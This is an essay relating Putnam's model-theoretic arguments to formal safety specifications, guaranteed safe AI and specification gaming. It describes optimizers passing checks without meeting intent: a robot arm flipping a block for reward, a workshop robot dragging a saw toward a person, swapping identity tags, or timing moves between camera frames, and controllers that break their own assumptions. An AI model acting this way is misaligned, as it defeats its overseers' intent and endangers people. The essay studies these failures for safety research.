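# Optimizers as Searchers for Unintended Models of Formal Safety Specifications

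## Formulas, interpretations and the question about optimizers

A formal specification is a condition, written in logic or mathematics, that a system's behaviour or output must satisfy. Engineers write such conditions for aircraft controllers, medical devices and cryptographic software because a computer can then check, and sometimes prove, that a design meets them. Some AI safety researchers want to do the same for conditions as broad as "harms nobody" or "is honest". The formula then stands in for its intended content, which is whatever its writers wanted it to ensure, and a system can satisfy the formula but still violate that content.

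The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, from the 1970s on, that a theory alone never determines what its words refer to, since many ways of matching the words to things make all of its sentences true. He was arguing against a view about truth, not writing about safety engineering. But people now give formal conditions to powerful search programs, and it is natural to suspect that such a program will look through the unintended interpretations for a convenient one. Judging this suspicion requires a little logic, and one small example covers most of it.

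### A robot, two people and a hazard zone

An example workshop contains a robot, a circular saw and two people, Ana and Ben. The hazard zone is a yellow rectangle painted on the floor around the saw. The owner wants a rule that no person is in the hazard zone.

A formal language consists of a stock of symbols and a grammar that settles which strings of symbols count as sentences. This one needs three names, *a*, *b* and *r*, and two predicates, which are symbols that hold or fail to hold of things: *Person* and *InZone*. The rule becomes

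∀x (Person(x) → ¬InZone(x))

or, in English, "for every thing x, if x is a person then x is not in the zone". The language is first-order, which means that "every" ranges over things and not over sets of things. It has no symbol for the saw, and that will matter.

An interpretation gives these marks meaning. It fixes a domain (the collection of things under discussion), picks a thing from the domain for each name, and picks a set of things from the domain for each predicate. Logicians call the domain together with these choices a structure. In the intended structure, the domain contains Ana, Ben and the robot, each name refers to the thing one would expect, *Person* gets the set {Ana, Ben}, and *InZone* gets the set of things standing inside the rectangle. Suppose only the robot is standing there.

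We can then check whether a formula is true in a structure by looking up what its symbols refer to. *Person(a)* is true if what *a* names is in the set for *Person*. The rule is true if every member of the domain passes the test "not a person, or not in the zone". Ana passes because she is outside the rectangle, and so does Ben. The robot is inside the rectangle but passes because it is not a person, so the rule is true. If Ana steps over the yellow line, the rule becomes false.

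Here, a "model" of a sentence always means a structure that makes the sentence true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* calls a misreading of a meaningful sentence an "unintended model" if the sentence is still true under that misreading. Such misreadings are easy to construct. The table compares the intended structure with two others.

| Symbol | Intended | Swapped | Numerical |
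|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Ana | the robot | 1 |
| *b* | Ben | Ben | 2 |
| *r* | the robot | Ana | 3 |
| *Person* | {Ana, Ben} | {the robot, Ben} | {1, 2} |
| *InZone* | {the robot} | {Ana} | {3} |

Every sentence of the language that is true in the intended column, including the rule, is true in all three. In the swapped column, "person" applies to the robot and "in the zone" applies to Ana, and the two mistakes cancel out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* gives a similar example with three sprinters. The sentences about which of them are Jamaican stay true when the names are reshuffled, and also when the sprinters are replaced by the numbers 3, 4 and 5 and "is Jamaican" is read as "is odd".

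Structures related in this way are isomorphic, which means that a one-to-one pairing between their domains matches the object each name refers to in one structure with the object it refers to in the other, and likewise matches the sets assigned to each predicate. No sentence of the language can be true in one structure and false in the other.

Other models of the rule are not isomorphic to the intended one. The rule is true when the zone is empty. It is also true when nothing counts as a person, in which case Ana may stand beside the blade without falsifying it. One sentence leaves many interpretations open. If the symbols may take any meaning over these three objects, there are 1,728 structures, and the rule is true in 729 of them. If the words keep their intended meanings and only the positions vary, there are eight arrangements, and the rule is true in two of them, when the zone is empty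 or when only the robot is in it.

Those eight arrangements show a second, more practical use of structures. A structure can represent a state of the world under a fixed reading of the words, rather than a rival reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of databases, where each possible state of the database is a structure and a yes-or-no query is a sentence that is true in some of those states and false in others.

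A set of sentences entails another sentence if every model of the set is also a model of that sentence. The rule and *Person(a)* together entail *¬InZone(a)*. The rule alone does not, because it has models in which *a* is in the zone but is not a person. In first-order logic, a set of sentences entails a sentence exactly when the sentence can be proved from the set, so a program can establish entailment by manipulating symbols without access to their meaning.

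Adding sentences to a theory (the set of sentences one holds true) cannot exclude every unintended model, because sentences can at most fix a model's structure, not which objects occupy it. Suppose the theory includes the rule, the statement that *a*, *b* and *r* are three different things and the only things there are, and the facts *Person(a)*, *Person(b)*, *¬Person(r)* and *InZone(r)*. Every model then has the same structure, with three things, two of them persons and the third in the zone. A theory like this, whose models are all isomorphic, is called categorical. Its models still include the swapped column and the numerical one.

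A first-order theory with an infinite model is never categorical, meaning that it always has models that are not isomorphic to each other. For example, the logician Abraham Robinson built a structure that satisfies exactly the same first-order sentences as the real numbers but also contains infinitesimals, numbers greater than zero and smaller than every ordinary positive fraction.

### Safety predicates and guaranteed safe AI

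A safety predicate is a formally defined property, such as "harms" or "is honest", that appears in a specification. It gives a proof a defined subject. A program cannot prove that a robot is safe in the everyday sense, but it can perhaps prove that the robot never brings about a state in which a certain formula is true.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made this the basis of a general approach to AI safety with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. (Here "model" has the engineer's sense of a description, not the logician's sense of a thing described.) A safety specification states which effects are acceptable, in the world model's terms. A verifier then produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the simplest case, the certificate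 is a proof that the descriptions of the workshop and the robot's controller together entail that the rule holds at every moment. Where a full proof isn't feasible, they would accept a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation.

The workshop rule turns out to be a poor one. Human behaviour is hard to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model may list a set of things each person might do, all of which the verifier must cover. If Ana might walk into the rectangle, a controller can guarantee the rule only by stopping her, with a locked gate or a metal arm. The owner presumably wanted the robot not to cause anyone's injury, which is close to the leading example in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a system that never takes an action which may plausibly cause a human to be harmed. Writing that down requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Proposals for each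 exist, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, with edge cases on which people disagree, and that whether a piece of advice does harm can depend on far-flung facts about the world.

They discuss some ways around the difficulty. One is a conservative predicate, a condition sufficient for safety but not necessary for it. In the workshop, that might be "the saw has no power while anyone is in the building", which rules out many harmless situations. They also require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, unlike an open-ended score, so that the robot gains nothing by optimizing further once it has met the condition.

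Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. By this estimate, a controller that provably meets the specification inside the world model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and there are a thousand steps, this lower bound is about 37 per cent, so even a small error rate in the world model greatly weakens the guarantee. The formula doesn't account for the gap between the specification and its intended content, so a robot could be certain to meet the specification and still not do what was intended.

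The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme in this spirit, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple first directed. Its aims in 2024 were to show that advanced AI could work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verifying "gatekeeper". The programme has since moved £18 million earmarked for machine learning to tools for formal modelling and verification, and chosen cybersecurity as its first field of application. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change of plan to the speed of AI progress, which made it less useful to train specialised AI systems for the job. Nora Ammann has now succeeded Dalrymple as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely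 than before. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann also makes an observation that bears directly on Putnam. As proof search gets easier, trust in a result depends more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, because proofs take these for granted. AI agents can take over the proving, but people still have to judge whether the formula was the right one.

### Optimizers and specification gaming

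An optimizer is any process that searches many candidates and selects those that score well. Examples include a solver looking for values that satisfy an equation, a theorem prover trying out steps, a training algorithm adjusting a neural network, and an agent comparing plans. An optimizer does not need to understand a specification or want anything to find candidates that satisfy it.

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In a classic case from 2017, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The researchers rewarded the arm according to the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Instead of the harder task of stacking, the arm learned to flip the red block upside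 down, which also raised its bottom face.

Such an outcome may be called an unintended solution. It is reachable and passes the formal test but violates the intended content. The workshop rule also has unintended solutions, even if every word of it means exactly what the owner meant. For example, the robot can drag the saw out of the yellow rectangle and leave it running at Ben's elbow. This satisfies the rule because no person is in the hazard zone.

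A solution can be surprising without being unintended in this sense. Krakovna and colleagues compare the flipped block with Move 37, which astonished human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win its second game against Lee Sedol. Move 37 was an unexpected way of achieving what AlphaGo's designers wanted. The researchers place the two cases on a spectrum and concede that nobody has an objective way to tell such cases apart.

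Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm may match human judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it once a system optimizes for the proxy, so a specification has to be more accurate when the system plans well. The yellow rectangle, for example, is a good proxy for danger as long as nobody in the workshop has a reason to move the saw.

### The claim about Putnam and search

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) presents Putnam's argument that there are too many ways of mapping our symbols onto the world for anything to single out the right one. In *Putnam's Paradox*, the philosopher David Lewis, before attacking the thesis, paraphrased it as the claim that almost any world will afford some scheme of reference on which we come out right. Applied to engineering, the thesis suggests that a strong optimizer aimed at a formal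 definition of harm or honesty will sooner or later find an unintended model and exploit it, because many interpretations fit the definition and the optimizer searches for the ones that suit it. It also suggests that we could have predicted this from logic alone.

If that were correct, it would be a very serious problem for guaranteed safe AI. Putnam's argument applies to every theory, however many safety clauses it has, so adding clauses would be futile. Yet clauses do seem to help. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the Lego task also needed the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. These two conditions rule out the flip, but they don't reduce the number of permuted interpretations.

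Nearly every useful specification has many models, and this is not a defect. The axioms for abelian groups (structures with a well-behaved addition, such as the integers) have endless non-isomorphic models because mathematicians intend the axioms to describe a whole class of structures. Similarly, any number of programs can satisfy "Sort this list." The workshop rule allows the robot to stand inside or outside the rectangle, and the owner does not care which. A specification that allowed exactly one outcome would be a script, and there would be no point in running a search against it.

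Safety therefore depends on whether any permitted outcomes are bad and whether the optimizer can reach them. The swapped reading of the workshop, in which "person" applies to the robot, does not move Ana, Ben or the saw. The robot can drag the saw to Ben's elbow without changing what any word means. It searches over movements, so the claim is unsupported without some reason to think that Putnam's surplus interpretations ever make a new movement available to it.

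## What Putnam's arguments prove, and what reinterpretation leaves unchanged

Putnam argued against what he called metaphysical realism. On this view, even an ideal theory, one that passes every test people could devise, might be false, because its words refer to a world that is the way it is regardless of our evidence. He gave two arguments that neither a theory nor its fit with observation can settle what its words refer to. These have different consequences for a search program. The permutation argument reshuffles the things that words refer to without changing the truth value of any sentence. The completeness argument produces a model of any consistent theory, and models produced this way can differ on the truth value of any sentence the theory neither proves nor refutes.

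### Permuting the objects

Putnam (1981), in the *Appendix* to *Reason, Truth and History*, stated the permutation result for possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. An interpretation, in his sense, specifies which things each predicate applies to in every possible world. It is non-trivial if at least one predicate applies to some things but not all in at least one world. According to the theorem, for any non-trivial interpretation *I*, there is another interpretation *J* that differs from *I* in what the predicates apply to but makes the same sentences true as *I* does in every possible world.

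The workshop is small enough for us to build a *J* by hand. Its possible worlds are the eight arrangements of Ana, Ben and the robot inside or outside the yellow rectangle, and *I* is the reading the owner had in mind. A permutation is a one-to-one rearrangement of a set of things. We use the permutation that swaps Ana with the robot and maps Ben to himself. It only changes which thing stands in for which when we read the formula.

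In each world, *J* replaces every thing in a predicate's set under *I* with that thing's counterpart. *Person* has the set {Ana, Ben} under *I*, so it has {the robot, Ben} under *J*. In the world where only Ana is inside the rectangle, *InZone* has the set {Ana} under *I*, so it has {the robot} under *J*. The theorem covers only predicates, but names work the same way, so under *J* the name *a* refers to the robot and *r* refers to Ana. The table shows what happens to the rule that no person is in the zone.

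| Inside the rectangle | *InZone* under *J* | Rule under *I* | Rule under *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| nobody | nobody | true | true |
| Ana | the robot | false | false |
| Ben | Ben | false | false |
| the robot | Ana | true | true |
| Ana, Ben | the robot, Ben | false | false |
| Ana, the robot | Ana, the robot | false | false |
| Ben, the robot | Ana, Ben | false | false |
| all three | all three | false | false |

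The "swapped" reading in the earlier table was this *J* in the one world where only the robot is in the zone. The two readings also agree in the other seven worlds. A thing is in a predicate's set under *I* exactly when its counterpart is in the predicate's set under *J*, and "every thing" covers the same three objects under both. Agreement about the simplest sentences therefore extends to every sentence built from them.

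The permutation may differ from world to world. Putnam's proof requires only that, in a world where some predicate applies to some things and not others, the permutation changes that predicate's set. For a one-place predicate such as *Person*, swapping a member of the set with a non-member always does this. For a relation, it is sometimes impossible. In *Note on a theorem of Putnam's*, Barr reports a counterexample from the linguist Ed Keenan, the relation of equality on a set of two things. Equality pairs each thing with itself, so every permutation leaves it unchanged, and no other relation on two things satisfies the same sentences. Barr uses a different construction to prove that the theorem holds on infinite domains. The error in Putnam's proof does not affect the workshop, which has only one-place predicates.

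Putnam's own example is the sentence "A cat is on a mat", which Abbott and Hauser (1995) go through case by case in *Realism, model theory, and linguistic semantics*. In worlds where some cat is on a mat and some cherry is on a tree, "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees on the new reading, and the sentence is true on both readings. In worlds where a cat is on a mat but no cherry is on a tree, both words keep their usual reference. In all the remaining worlds no cat is on a mat, so the new reading only has to keep the sentence false, which Putnam does using quarks. Our own world has cats on mats and cherries on trees, so "cat" refers to cherries here on the new reading, even though the sentence has its usual truth value in every possible world.

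The reinterpretation is guaranteed to preserve the truth value of only that sentence. "A cat is asleep" would become false if "cat" referred to cherries and "asleep" kept its meaning. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) discusses a similar exchange of cats and dogs in which he supposes that all the other predicates change to match. A permutation makes all these changes at once.

### Models from consistency alone

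Putnam gave the first of these arguments, the completeness argument, in *Realism and Reason* (1977). He assumed that a theory T is consistent and correct about everything people could ever observe, that the world contains infinitely many things, and that T entails this. By Gödel's completeness theorem, every consistent first-order theory has a model. The upward Löwenheim–Skolem theorem then supplies a model of the same size as the world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. One can pair the members of this model one-to-one with the things in the world, and let each predicate apply to the things whose partners it applied to in the model. T is true of the world under this reading. If truth requires only some reading that fits the theory and the observations, an ideal theory cannot be false.

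In 1980 Putnam ruled out reinterpretations on which people would be calling a red ball green. He assumed a set of things and events that humans can observe, and required that words such as "red" and "touches" apply to them correctly. His construction puts the observable things themselves into the model, in place of the members that represented them. Observational words can then apply incorrectly only to things that nobody can observe, such as molecules too small to see.

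David Lewis thought the heavy mathematics added little. In *Putnam's Paradox* he pointed out that a consistent theory has a model, that an isomorphic copy of the model satisfies the same sentences, and that any world with enough things in it can contain such a copy. On this argument, an ideal theory could be wrong only about the size of the world, for example by describing a finite world as infinite. Lewis found that conclusion incredible. He also noted that the mathematician Max Newman had anticipated the argument, apart from some mathematical detail, in a 1928 criticism of Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman objected that any collection with the right number of things can be given any structure one likes, so on Russell's view we would know little more than how many things there are.

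The theorems behind the argument also supply models that are not isomorphic to each other. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, traces such models to papers that the logician Thoralf Skolem published between 1922 and 1934. Skolem observed that if the axioms of set theory have a model, they have a countable one, whose members can be numbered first, second, third and so on. This is compatible with the axioms entailing that some sets are uncountable. In a countable model, "this set is uncountable" means that the model contains no pairing of the set's members with the whole numbers, though a pairing may still exist outside the model.

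Two models can differ in size and still make exactly the same sentences of the language true. But if a theory T does not prove a sentence φ, then T together with ¬φ is consistent, so by the completeness theorem T has a model in which φ is false. If T does not prove ¬φ either, it also has a model in which φ is true, and the two models differ on φ.

Putnam's example was "V = L", an axiom that Gödel put forward in 1938. It states that every set is constructible, meaning that a certain step-by-step procedure of definition eventually reaches it. The usual axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and Gödel himself came to think it false. Putnam proved that, for any countable collection of real numbers, set theory with this axiom added has a model containing that collection. The collection could encode the result of every measurement that anyone will ever make, so no measurement could count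 against V = L. Putnam concluded that if only our theories and measurements fix what we mean by "set", the axiom is true in some intended models and false in others. Similarly, he thought that extraterrestrial mathematicians who rejected the axiom of choice would not simply be making a mistake.

He also considered the theory that consists of every true sentence of a language. It too has infinitely many interpretations, but they agree about every sentence in the theory. A stronger logic does not easily rule out the unintended interpretations. In second-order logic, "every" can range over sets as well as things, and some philosophers hoped that this would single out the intended structure of mathematics. Putnam replied that second-order sentences also have unintended interpretations, in which "every set" leaves some sets out.

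### The optimizer's choice under a permuted reading

Let W be the collection of worlds that an optimizer can bring about, where a world is a whole course of events, including whatever the optimizer does. For a specification φ and an interpretation *I*, the permitted worlds are

Perm(φ, *I*) = {w ∈ W : φ is true in w under *I*}

If *I* and *J* make φ true in exactly the same worlds, then Perm(φ, *I*) = Perm(φ, *J*), so the best outcome in each set is the same.

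The score by which an optimizer ranks outcomes is also the same under *I* and *J*. Suppose that the robot should cut as many planks as it can without breaking the rule. If the score is the number on a mechanical counter, it does not depend on what any word means. If the owner instead defines the score in the formal language, then for every number *q*, the sentence "the score is at least *q*" is true in the same worlds under *I* and *J*, so each world has the same score under both.

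Theorem provers are an even simpler case, because a string of symbols that is a proof under *I* is also a proof under *J*. Putnam made a related observation in 1980 about the idea that the brain computes in an inner language. A program for using such a language, like any program, refers only to what is inside the computer, and Putnam found it mysterious how the language's symbols could refer to anything outside. Predicting the program's output doesn't require solving this mystery, because the output stays the same if the symbols' referents change but every internal step does not.

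We can even imagine a robot that somehow understands the rule in *J*'s sense and tries to keep itself and Ben out of what *J* calls the zone. But the robot is in *J*'s zone exactly when Ana is inside the painted rectangle, so in practice it keeps Ana and Ben away from the saw. Nothing would be wrong with its behavior, so the owner could watch it for years without noticing a problem.

The permutation argument therefore gives no reason to expect specification gaming. The robot could still drag the saw to Ben's elbow even if *I* were the only interpretation.

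The number of unintended interpretations in Putnam's argument is also no reason to expect bad outcomes, because these interpretations all permit the same outcomes. Three objects have six permutations and twenty have about 2.4 quintillion, but none of these adds a world to the permitted set. Gaifman counts isomorphic models as the same interpretation, which is the right way to count when predicting an optimizer's choice, provided the match holds in every world. Iseda (1997), in *Putnam's model theoretic argument*, defends Putnam with what may be a fair worry about meaning, comparing our situation to tossing a coin. There are overwhelmingly many unintended interpretations and we can't control which one we get, so we are about as likely to mean what we want to mean as to throw a hundred heads in a row.

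Without that proviso, a reinterpretation can change what the rule forbids. Suppose that only the robot is inside the rectangle at present, and read "in the zone" as "is the robot". Every sentence of the workshop language keeps its present truth value. But on this reading the rule is true in all eight worlds, including those where Ana walks up to the blade, so it no longer forbids anything. Putnam's 1977 argument is about truth in the actual world, and the readings it supplies may give sentences different truth values in other worlds. An optimizer chooses among worlds that are not yet actual, so the invariance holds only if the readings agree in every possible world, as they do in the 1981 theorem. The invariance also doesn't cover models that disagree about an open sentence, and an optimizer can exploit a specification that fails to entail what its writers wanted.

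### Rereading one word

The invariance also depends on changing the whole language together. Suppose the robot's software uses *J*'s reading of *Person* but not of *InZone*. "Person" now applies to the robot and Ben, while "in the zone" still means inside the yellow rectangle. The rule is true when the rectangle is empty and when only Ana is in it, so it permits Ana to stand beside the blade. It also forbids the robot to stand in the rectangle by itself, which the owner was happy to allow. An ordinary labelling error could have this effect, for example if someone swapped Ana's and the robot's tags while the cameras went on reporting positions correctly.

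In the workshop, any such change to *Person* alone alters what the rule permits. If the new set of "persons" differs from {Ana, Ben}, some object belongs to only one of the two sets. In the world where that object stands alone in the rectangle, the rule is false on the reading that counts it as a person and true on the other. A reading that varies from world to world can avoid this, but only if who counts as a "person" depends on who is standing where. Likewise, rereading only the word "harms" in a longer specification changes the permitted outcomes whenever the optimizer can reach a world where the specification holds on one reading and fails on the other.

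Changing a single word in a sentence does sometimes leave it true in the same circumstances. Abbott and Hauser point out that this holds for "Someone is buying a car" and "Someone is selling a car", so a specification consisting of that one sentence would permit the same outcomes with either verb. The choice of verb would matter in other sentences, such as those about who drives the car home. Abbott and Hauser are not sure that anyone could construct an example like Putnam's by changing the reference of one word rather than two.

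People who write safety specifications usually add or change a few words at a time in a language that already has a meaning. Lewis describes this situation with a detective who announces that "Jack the Ripper" did certain things. If one person did them, the name now refers to that person. Lewis calls this account of reference local descriptivism and thinks it is a substantial part of the truth. An engineer who defines "harm" in terms of bodies, injuries and movements is doing much the same as the detective. Putnam's conclusion follows only if we try to introduce the entire vocabulary at once by description, with no older words to describe it in. Lewis calls that global descriptivism and takes Putnam to have refuted it.

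A local description can still fail to fit exactly one person. If nobody fits the detective's description perfectly, the name may refer to whoever comes closest. If two people fit it equally well, Lewis says the name refers equally to both. His scientific example, taken from the philosopher Hartry Field, is the word "mass" in Newtonian physics. Lewis accepts that this kind of indeterminacy exists, and calls it moderate because the rival interpretations have much in common. It is a more practical worry than the example of cherries on trees, because two readings of "harm" might agree about every accident on record and disagree about a plan that nobody has tried yet.

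### Conforming to a constraint

An obvious reply to Putnam is that something besides theory ties words to things, such as the causal link between cats and our use of the word "cat". Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", since the word "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as "cat". Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the causal link itself, not just make our description of the link true. A notice in the workshop explaining what "in the zone" refers to is one more set of sentences that a permuted reading can make true, but a pressure mat under the rectangle responds to weight whatever the notice means. Lewis admitted that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of each new answer refer to and never lose the debate, but he did not think this made the sceptic right. The philosopher Michael Resnik added that a constraint on models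 need not correspond to any sentence of the theory, because a model can meet conditions the theory cannot express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus for Lewis and Resnik, though Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button have defended versions of Putnam's argument against them.

Putnam meant his argument to show that metaphysical realism leads to an absurd result, as he explained in a 1994 passage that Holliday quotes in *New Philosophy for a New Millennium*. He did not think that "cat" might refer to cherries. At the end of *Models and Reality*, he blamed the puzzle on the idea that people could know everything about how to use their language and still have to find an interpretation for it. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he wrote. By 1994 he had given up the alternative to realism that he had built on the argument. He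 now held a position he called "natural realism", in which perception puts people in direct contact with things, so no interpretation is needed to connect them. He still thought that radical indeterminacy refuted any philosophy that led to it.

Lewis had a particular constraint in mind, one that he credits to G. H. Merrill. Most classes of things are arbitrary jumbles, and only a few follow real similarities and differences in nature. Lewis calls the members of this minority eligible to serve as referents, and he makes eligibility a matter of degree. Fundamental physical properties such as mass and charge rank highest. Other classes rank lower as the chain of definitions needed to reach them gets longer, so that cats and puddles rank well below charge but far above a random assortment. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between having eligible referents and making the theory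 true. In the workshop, *I* and *J* tie on truth, and *I* wins on eligibility because Ana and Ben are both human beings, whereas the robot and Ben have little in common that they do not share with Ana. (Inductive bias, a learning system's tendency to favour some generalizations over others, is a rough counterpart of eligibility.)

Eligibility is much better at excluding absurd readings than at deciding between similar ones. Lewis concedes that brief temporal stages of rabbits are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all, and he is vague about how to balance eligibility against truth. So eligibility is most useful for excluding readings like *J*, which would not have changed the robot's behaviour anyway.

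In a real controller, cameras and motors help fix what some of the words refer to, however philosophers explain that connection. Once "in the zone" refers to a particular patch of floor, we can no longer permute the whole language, so we lose the guarantee that every sentence keeps its truth value. If no words were fixed, a robot could take "person" to mean almost anything and Ana would be as safe as before, provided that it reinterpreted everything else to match. But when "in the zone" is fixed, a mistake about "person" can leave her beside the blade.

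## Which unintended models can change what an optimizer does

Reinterpreting a whole language at once leaves the permitted outcomes as they were, so the models that matter to an optimizer must differ from the intended one in some other way. Let φ be a specification, ψ its intended content, and W the set of worlds that the optimizer can bring about. The exploitable gap between φ and ψ is

Gap(φ, ψ) = {w ∈ W : φ is true in w and ψ is false in w}

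and its members are the unintended solutions. In the workshop, φ is the rule that no person is in the yellow rectangle. Suppose that ψ is the condition that nobody is within reach of the running saw. The world in which the robot has dragged the saw to Ben's elbow is then in the gap.

Software engineers have a standard way of showing that a gap is empty. It comes from Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, and Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it as the Zave–Jackson validation formula. In our letters, it is

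D, φ ⊢ ψ

where D is domain knowledge, meaning facts about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, and ⊢ means that the statements on the left prove the one on the right. The formula is needed because φ and ψ are about different things. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, locates requirements in the environment, whereas a specification has to give a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing any more about the environment. D connects the two. In the workshop, it might include the statement that the saw and everything within its reach are inside the yellow rectangle. Given that statement, the rule does entail that nobody is within reach of the saw.

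But the statement is a fact only if the robot can't move the saw. D has to be true in every world in W, and a more capable optimizer can bring about more worlds, so fewer statements qualify as domain knowledge. The owner's rule may have been good enough for last year's robot, which couldn't move the saw.

A proof can fail even when there is no gap. Suppose the saw is bolted to the concrete, but D omits this fact. Then D and φ have a model in which the saw is at Ben's elbow, so they do not entail ψ, but no robot can put it there. Most unintended models are harmless, either because no robot can make them actual or because ψ is true in them too.

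### Three ways to pass the test

So far, the specification's words have kept their meanings and the optimizer has changed only the world. It can also pass a test it should fail by changing whatever determines those meanings, such as a sensor, a definition or a human rater, or by getting a faulty checker to accept its result. Suppose the workshop software identifies people by electronic tags and examines one camera image per second.

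| What the robot does | Rule as the owner reads it | Rule as the software reads it | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| drags the saw to Ben's elbow | true | true | accepts |
| swaps tags with Ana, who then walks up to the blade | false | true | accepts |
| hurries Ben past the blade between two images | false | false | accepts |

The tag swap is the closest of these to Putnam's reinterpretations. It has the same effect as the labelling error in which "person" applied to the robot and Ben, except that now the robot causes the error. A better formula would not help if it still contained the word "person". University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a glossary based on a 1997 paper by Zave and Jackson, distinguishes a definition, which explains a formal term using other terms, from a designation, which informally describes what a basic term refers to in the environment. An optimizer with access to the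 files can edit a definition, but to interfere with a designation it has to act on whatever connects the term to the world, which here is the tags. If "harmful" means whatever a rater labels as harmful, persuading the rater has the same effect as swapping the tags.

Whether a case belongs in the first or second row depends partly on how we define the formula's terms. Suppose the robot scrubs off the yellow paint and repaints it in a corner. If "in the zone" means "inside the yellow rectangle, wherever it is", the robot has changed the world and left the interpretation fixed. If it means a certain patch of floor, which the cameras recognise by its paint, the robot has changed the interpretation. The distinction is still useful because it suggests what to repair. The owner should rewrite the formula for cases in the first row, protect the tags for the second, and fix the checking program for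 the third.

### Two test cases for nonuniqueness

A description with only one model can still be unsafe, and a theory can have a great many models without being dangerous, so having many interpretations is not what makes a specification easy to game.

For the first, we need a world that logic can describe as completely as possible. Lecture notes from UC San Diego include the theorem that every finite structure in a finite language is, up to isomorphism, the only model of some first-order sentence. Such a sentence lists every object in the structure and what is true of it, much like the categorical theory of the workshop.

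Suppose the workshop floor is a row of three squares, the first painted yellow. The saw, Ana and Ben are each in one of the squares, so there are 27 arrangements. These arrangements are the elements of our structure. One sentence can describe where everything is in each arrangement and which arrangements the robot can turn into which others. We define "safe" to mean that neither Ana nor Ben is on the yellow square. Twelve arrangements are safe by this definition, but in six of them the saw shares a square with Ana, Ben or both. A robot that can push the saw can therefore game the definition, even though the description of its world has only one model up to isomorphism.

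The definition allows 12 different arrangements, but so does a better definition, which is that nobody shares a square with the saw. The two differ only in which arrangements they allow.

The second case is arithmetic. The usual first-order axioms for the whole numbers, the Peano axioms, are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also have nonstandard models, which contain extra numbers larger than all the ordinary ones. Suppose a prover derives from these axioms that, for every number *n*, a controller has the saw switched off at step *n* if anyone is in the building. A proof establishes its conclusion in every model of the axioms, including the ordinary numbers, so the conclusion holds at every step the controller will ever reach, regardless of how many other models there are.

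Some truths about ordinary numbers are false in some nonstandard model, so they can't be proved from the axioms. A prover may therefore fail to certify a safe controller, which is a nuisance for the owner but doesn't put Ana in danger. A machine also can't calculate with nonstandard numbers, since Stanley Tennenbaum showed in 1959 that no program can compute addition or multiplication in a countable nonstandard model.

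This reassurance depends on the axioms being true of the ordinary numbers. Suppose we add to the Peano axioms the false statement that some proof from them ends in "0 = 1". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the enlarged theory is consistent if the Peano axioms are. Suppose also that a controller keeps the saw running while it goes through all possible proofs from the Peano axioms one at a time, and cuts the power when it finds one that ends in "0 = 1". The enlarged theory proves that the controller will eventually cut the power, but in reality it never will. All models of the enlarged theory are nonstandard, and in each of them the power goes off at a step numbered higher than every ordinary number. A search for the controller that cuts the most planks and provably stops would rate this design very highly.

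Nobody would add that axiom to a world model on purpose, but more ordinary false axioms have the same effect. If the blade in the world model stops as soon as the power goes off, but the real blade spins for another eight seconds, then a safety proof based on that model doesn't show that the real saw is safe.

Unintended models can change what an optimizer achieves in two situations. In the first, several models of the specification represent possible outcomes, and the optimizer chooses which outcome occurs. In the second, the axioms are false in the intended model, so proofs from them apply only to unintended models.

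### Controllers that break their own assumptions

Computer scientists have studied the first situation closely in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of a controller from a logical specification. The software treats the task as a game. At each step the environment chooses some inputs and the controller chooses some outputs, and the controller has to make the specification true however the environment plays. Hardly any controller can succeed in every conceivable environment, so engineers state assumptions about the environment, and the specification becomes

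Ass → Gua

or "if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold". In logic, a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. A controller can therefore win by making an assumption false.

Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, give an example with two signals, *r* for a request from the environment and *g* for a grant from the controller. The assumptions are that requests never stop coming for good, and that after making a request the environment doesn't make another until it has received a grant. The guarantee is that a grant follows each request at the next step. In temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic, the specification is

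(GF r ∧ G(r → X(¬r W g))) → G(r → X g)

G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". The formula ¬r W g means that no request comes before the first grant, and that no request ever comes if there is never a grant.

The obvious controller grants each request at the next step, but another controller never grants anything. With this second controller, the environment breaks the second assumption if it makes more than one request, and the first if it makes only one or none. At least one assumption is false in every case, so the specification is true and the useless controller is formally correct. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a football coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the players.

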